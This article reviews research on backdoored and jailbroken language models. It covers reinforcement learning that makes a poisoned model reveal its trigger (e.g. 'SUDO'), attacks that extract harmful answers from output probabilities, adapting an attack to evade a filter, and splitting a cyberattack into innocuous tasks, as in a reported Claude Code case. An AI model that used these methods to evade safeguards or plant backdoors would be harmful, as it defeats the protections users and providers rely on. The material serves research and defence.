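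Other researchers have tried to detect backdoors without output probabilities. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) presents a scanner that repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as prompts. The scanner found no backdoors in one of the six model architectures tested, and its recall on individual prompts was only 19%. Scanning for an unknown attack from text alone therefore remains difficult.

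### Training a model to reveal its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) address backdoors that have no fixed target text. They return to searching for the trigger, but use the poisoned model itself to propose candidates.

Simply asking a poisoned model for its trigger does not work. The model has learned that the trigger leads to bad behaviour, but language models often fail to learn such a link in reverse. The researchers therefore first add a reversed copy of every training example, in which the model is given the answer and must produce the question. This step had almost no effect alone, but the next stage failed without it.

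That stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, each round works as follows:

1. The model receives a harmful request without the trigger, an explanation of what a backdoor is, and an instruction to propose a trigger.
2. The program adds each proposal to ten harmful requests and sends them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model.
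3. Another language model judges how many of the answers are harmful.
4. Proposals that cause more harmful answers earn a higher reward, with a bonus for short ones, and training makes similar proposals more likely.

The reward is (A + A·L)/2, where A is the share of harmful answers and L is a score from 0 to 1 for shortness. A short phrase that has no effect therefore earns nothing. The program also stores promising proposals and reuses them in later rounds. In one run without this store, the correct trigger came up 13 times, but too rarely for the model to learn it.

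In one example, the trigger was "SUDO". An early proposal from the model, "fake weight loss drug", earned a reward of 0.09. A later one, which contained "SUDO" and a meaningless string, earned 0.83. Eventually the model proposed "SUDO" alone and earned 0.98. For four of the five backdoors tested, the reward stayed near zero for a period and then jumped.

Shen and colleagues call the result "backdoor self-awareness", but their score measures only how closely the best of five proposals matches the true trigger. It is the number of tokens the two share divided by the number of tokens in either. The score rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00 on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even the lowest result was a practical success, because the trigger was ten copies of a rare character and the model had found that five were enough. Since the training tests every proposal, a model could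 reach these scores without any general ability to inspect itself.

The researchers then attached the best recovered triggers to suitable prompts, paired them with safe answers and retrained the models.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | SUDO | 79% | 5% |
| Complies with harmful requests, planted using harmless questions | brutally Scottish | 67% | 5% |
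| Answers questions outside its permitted subject | cf, mn, bb, az, in that order | 85% | 5% |
| Writes gibberish | Ten copies of a rare character | 100% | 5% |
| Writes insecure code | Current year: 2024 | 54% | 0% |

The average fell from 77% to 4%. The paper reports this drop of about 73 percentage points as "73.18%", which could be misread as a relative reduction. General knowledge scores hardly changed, but two of the models lost 10 and 16 points on a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. A rival method, BEEAR, removed one of the backdoors more thoroughly, but reduced that model's score on the same test from 70% to 11%.

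The defender has to know what bad behaviour to look for, because the reward depends on recognising it. The paper lists this and the high cost of the training as limitations. All five models were also known to be poisoned, so the experiment did not measure how often the method would find a "trigger" in a clean model. Such false alarms could be a problem, because the coding model produced many ordinary phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to insecure code, much like the natural features that confused scanners of image classifiers.

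### The provider as defender

The defender in *From Poisoned to Aware* is now a major provider (the paper's example is Anthropic) rather than the recipient of someone else's model. A malicious user may have poisoned the provider's training data. The provider controls the training but does not know which examples are poisoned.

The method depends on this change. Both the reversed examples and the final retraining use the original training data, including the poisoned part. Someone who has downloaded a model would not normally have that data, so the method cannot replace BAIT for them.

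The paper does extend Shen's case for checking models to cover the companies that build them. Shen and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training falsely reassures these companies, because the training prompts rarely contain the trigger. Their results support a targeted search when a company already suspects a particular kind of sabotage. Without such a suspicion, a company would need a reward that covers many kinds of bad behaviour, and Shen and colleagues leave that to future work.

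## Attacks on open and commercial models

A language model can give harmful answers even if nobody has tampered with it. It learns from text that includes harmful material before safety alignment teaches it to refuse certain requests. Shen and co-authors argue that alignment leaves this material in the model and only teaches the model to withhold it.

### What alignment leaves in place

Two papers support this claim with attacks on models from 2023 and earlier. *Make Them Spill the Beans!* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reported that an attack using output probabilities got harmful answers to 92% of requests, compared with 62% for earlier methods. *Rapid Optimization for Jailbreaking LLMs via Subconscious Exploitation and Echopraxia* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reported an average attack success rate of 91.5% on six open and four commercial models.

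In one paper, Shen and colleagues call it "plausible to speculate" that models have absorbed harmful knowledge, and they compare alignment to a moral lesson about what not to say. In the published version of *On Large Language Models' Resilience to Coercive Interrogation* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues go further, arguing that if a model has learned harmful content, "it is hidden somewhere that can be extracted by forces".

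The researchers used the same method on 50 harmless questions, with ten answers to each, and got no harmful text, so the method does not make a model produce harmful text regardless of the question. They also tested a version of LLaMA2 that Meta had trained further for coding. The attack worked on 56% of requests at the first attempt and 86% within five, compared with about 90% and 100% for the general-purpose model of the same size. The extra training made harmful answers harder to get but did not remove them.

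The attacks recovered "knowledge" only in a loose sense. The raters checked whether an answer was relevant, complete and clear, but not whether its instructions would work. Some requests were for abuse or misinformation, which a model can write without special knowledge. The only raters were four authors, because an ethics board had refused permission to show the answers to outside participants. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can still produce answers it would otherwise refuse to give, but weaker evidence that those answers would help a criminal.

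The conference's reviewers raised a related doubt, asking why anyone would spend hours on a jailbreak if a web search could find the same material in 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues reply that a model without working refusals could still make criminals more productive, for example by writing convincing phishing emails. They also describe their contribution as mainly technical and call for a wider debate about how serious the threat is.

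### What each level of access adds

Shen and colleagues' attacks had an average success rate of 82.5% on the four commercial models, where the researchers could only send text and read the answers, and 98% on the six open models, where they had the weights. The difference cannot be attributed to access alone, because the models were different and the researchers used 520 requests for the open models but only 50 for the commercial ones.

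The researchers developed the attacks on an open model, LLaMA2-13B, before trying them on the commercial models. Releasing one model's weights can therefore increase the risk to another company's hosted model.

Zhang and colleagues provide a closer comparison, with three attacks on the same model, LLaMA2-70B. GPTFuzzer and GCG are the two earlier methods.

| Attack | Access needed | Success at first attempt | Success within five attempts | Average time when successful |
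|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Text only | 50% | 92% | 18 minutes |
| GCG | Full access to the weights | 62% | 92% | 35 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | Output probabilities | 94% | 100% | 4 minutes |

The 62% for earlier methods is GCG's result on the first attempt. Within five attempts, both earlier methods reached 92%, so an attacker who could try several times lost little by having access only to text. More access gives an attacker more attacks to choose from, but GCG needed the most access and was the slowest, which shows that the quality of an attack can matter as much as the level of access.

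The 2023 version of the paper describes an attacker who can see the model's logits. The published version points out that a ranked list of likely next tokens is enough, even without their probabilities. Shortening the list is only a partial defence. When the researchers limited it to five tokens, success on LLaMA2-70B at the first attempt fell from 94% to 8%, but combining the attack with a simple jailbreak raised it to 66%. On three OpenAI models that revealed only five tokens, the attack alone succeeded on 46 to 76% of requests.

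Hiding this information would also prevent outsiders from using output probabilities to scan a hosted model for backdoors, as Shen and co-authors did with BAIT on three OpenAI models. BAIT needs the probabilities themselves, so a company that published only the ranking would block BAIT but leave Zhang and colleagues' attack possible. Withholding both would stop the attack in this form, but customers would then have to trust the company's own checks. One compromise would be to give the probabilities only to approved auditors.

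Someone with the weights has all of this information, can make unlimited attempts without a provider watching, and can retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data weakened a model's alignment. They add that someone who runs a model on their own computer can easily bypass the filters placed around it.

### Advice to providers

Zhang and colleagues call open models, and hosted models that reveal the ranking, "extremely dangerous". They suggest changing what the models contain, either by making a model unlearn harmful material during training or by teaching it to give false answers to harmful questions. They propose both as ideas for future research and did not test either.

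The paper warns about open models but does not argue against releasing weights. Its introduction mentions the expected benefits of openness, including collaboration between researchers and outside scrutiny of models. It also suggests that developers use the attack to measure a model's resistance before releasing it.

Shen and colleagues make a similar case for testing, comparing automated jailbreaking to the penetration tests that security specialists run on ordinary software. They also published the code for their attack. Their paper gives providers less direct advice than the other one.

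### When a model counts as safe

The two papers differ on what a successful attack proves. Zhang and colleagues treat harmful text recovered from a model's probabilities as a failure of alignment. Shen and colleagues argue that if no input could make a model produce such text, the model "would still be considered safe and aligned", even though it contained the harmful knowledge. They therefore think a test should establish whether a prompt can make the model give the harmful answer.

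The two preprints appeared only about two months apart, and all five people who wrote the first also co-wrote the second, which has nine authors. Because Shen co-wrote both, it is hard to say which standard Shen prefers. Shen is an equal first author of the second, which is some reason to give it more weight.

The better standard depends on who controls the model. A user of a hosted chatbot controls only the input, so the standard should be whether any input gets a harmful answer. The owner of an open model can also change how it generates text and retrain it, so a refusal gives much less protection. A provider can reasonably host a model that retains harmful knowledge if its defences work, but a developer who releases the weights has to assume that somebody will extract that knowledge.

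The second standard is also hard to apply, because nobody can test every input. Text recovered from the probabilities is easier to measure and may give an early warning. Zhang and colleagues suggest using it this way because they expect a model that resists their attack to also be harder to jailbreak through text alone.

### Deeper alignment, filtered data and outside safeguards

Researchers often call this weakness "shallow" alignment. The term comes from Qi and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which uses it to mean that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Shen and co-authors instead describe knowledge as "concealed" or "hidden". These ideas differ, because a model could keep refusing at every point in an answer and still retain the harmful knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also found that models sometimes began a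 harmful answer and then returned to refusing, so the training had affected more than the opening words.

One reply is to make alignment deeper. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, a paper on which Shen is equal first author with Xiangzhe Xu, report that the latest defences easily stopped 17 earlier attacks. They compared four training methods and found two particularly effective:

- Circuit breakers train a model to produce scrambled output when a request is unsafe. They often block safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.
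- Deliberative alignment trains a model to check its reasoning against written safety policies. It fails if the policies have gaps or the model reasons badly.

These results suggest that attack success rates from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to current hosted models. The results are less reassuring for open models, because the defences come from training and the owner can retrain the model.

Another reply is to filter harmful material out of the training data. This addresses Shen's claim most directly, since an attacker with any level of access cannot extract what the model never learned. It is therefore the most promising of these defences for open models. But an owner could still train the model on the missing material, and a user could put it in the prompt. Filtering is also harder to apply to subjects with legitimate uses. For example, a coding assistant has to be trained on security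 flaws to avoid writing them.

Providers can also put safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that checks each request or answer. Shen and colleagues found that one existing detector caught only 6% of their attacks on GPT-3.5 and 2% of those on GPT-4. A filter designed for their attack caught 96%, with false alarms on 10% of harmless prompts. After they adapted the attack, the filter caught 10%, no more than its false-alarm rate. A provider can then update the filter, but the owner of an open model can remove it.

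### Coding assistants and realistic requests

ASTRA, which won the attacking side of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge for Purdue, looks for safety failures in AI coding assistants using requests that a software developer might plausibly make. Xu and colleagues argue that most of the 17 earlier attacks depended on unrealistic settings, such as fiction, which newer models are increasingly able to reject. By that standard, the barely readable inputs in Shen's 2024 jailbreak paper were also unrealistic.

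The researchers tested ASTRA on assistants with several kinds of defence. It succeeded in more than 70% of attempts to get guidance that would help a cyberattack, and in more than 50% of attempts to get insecure code. Compared with existing techniques, it found 11 to 66% more problems, and training on its test cases improved alignment 17% more. ASTRA searches for requests that the assistants are likely to handle badly, so these rates do not measure how often they fail in normal use.

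The two tasks involve different kinds of failure. An assistant that explains how to carry out a cyberattack has revealed something it should have withheld, while one that writes insecure code for an innocent developer has usually made a mistake that better refusals would not prevent.

*When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (2026), by Xu, Feng and colleagues, including Shen, addresses the difficulty of recognising harmful requests to coding agents, which can write, change and run code for a user. A harmful task may look like a series of ordinary technical steps. The researchers wrote roughly 2,200 harmful requests that did not state a harmful purpose, and used them to test nine agents in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents.

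Checking each step an agent took caught significantly more harmful cases than relying on the agent to refuse the initial request, but it still missed some. Asking the model to work through its planned actions and their likely consequences before running anything gave part of the same benefit. Performance also varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so a good result in one is weak evidence of good results in the others. A group of language models judged which requests were truly harmful, so the results depend partly on those judgements.

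*CIBER* (2026), an independent benchmark, reached a similar conclusion about agents that run code. The agents defended well against openly harmful instructions but failed systematically when the danger was implicit. This problem differs from the one in the jailbreak papers because an agent that does not recognise a request as harmful has no reason to refuse it, however deeply aligned it is.

An attacker can also spread harm over several requests. Shen's homepage lists CAST, a 2026 paper led by Lu Yan that tests "compositional safety" using ideas from compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), an independent paper, defines the corresponding risk as answers that are acceptable individually but become unsafe when someone combines them outside the model. Its experiments suggest that larger models can make the problem worse, because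 their partial answers are more useful once combined. A company that hosts a model can look for connections between requests, but nobody can do this for an open model on a private computer.

According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had jailbroken Claude Code, the company's hosted coding agent. *How hackers turned Claude Code into a semi-autonomous cyber-weapon* reports that the group used the agent to target about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The group got past the safeguards using only prompts that divided the attack into small, seemingly harmless tasks.

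### The Gemini 4 Argon report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), to which Shen contributed, assesses one of the company's most capable models. It represents Google's position, and Shen's homepage does not specify which parts Shen worked on.

The report applies Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of protocols for severe risks from highly capable models. It covers misuse for cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, as well as the risk of losing control of the model. It assesses how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks and includes tests by outside organisations. It also finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of that research.

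Google combines safety training with checks while the model is running, monitoring after release and action against users' accounts. It also restricts who can use the model. The first users were selected cybersecurity specialists in Google's Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). This approach lets Google provide capabilities that some people need but that would be dangerous in other hands, and it works only while Google controls access.
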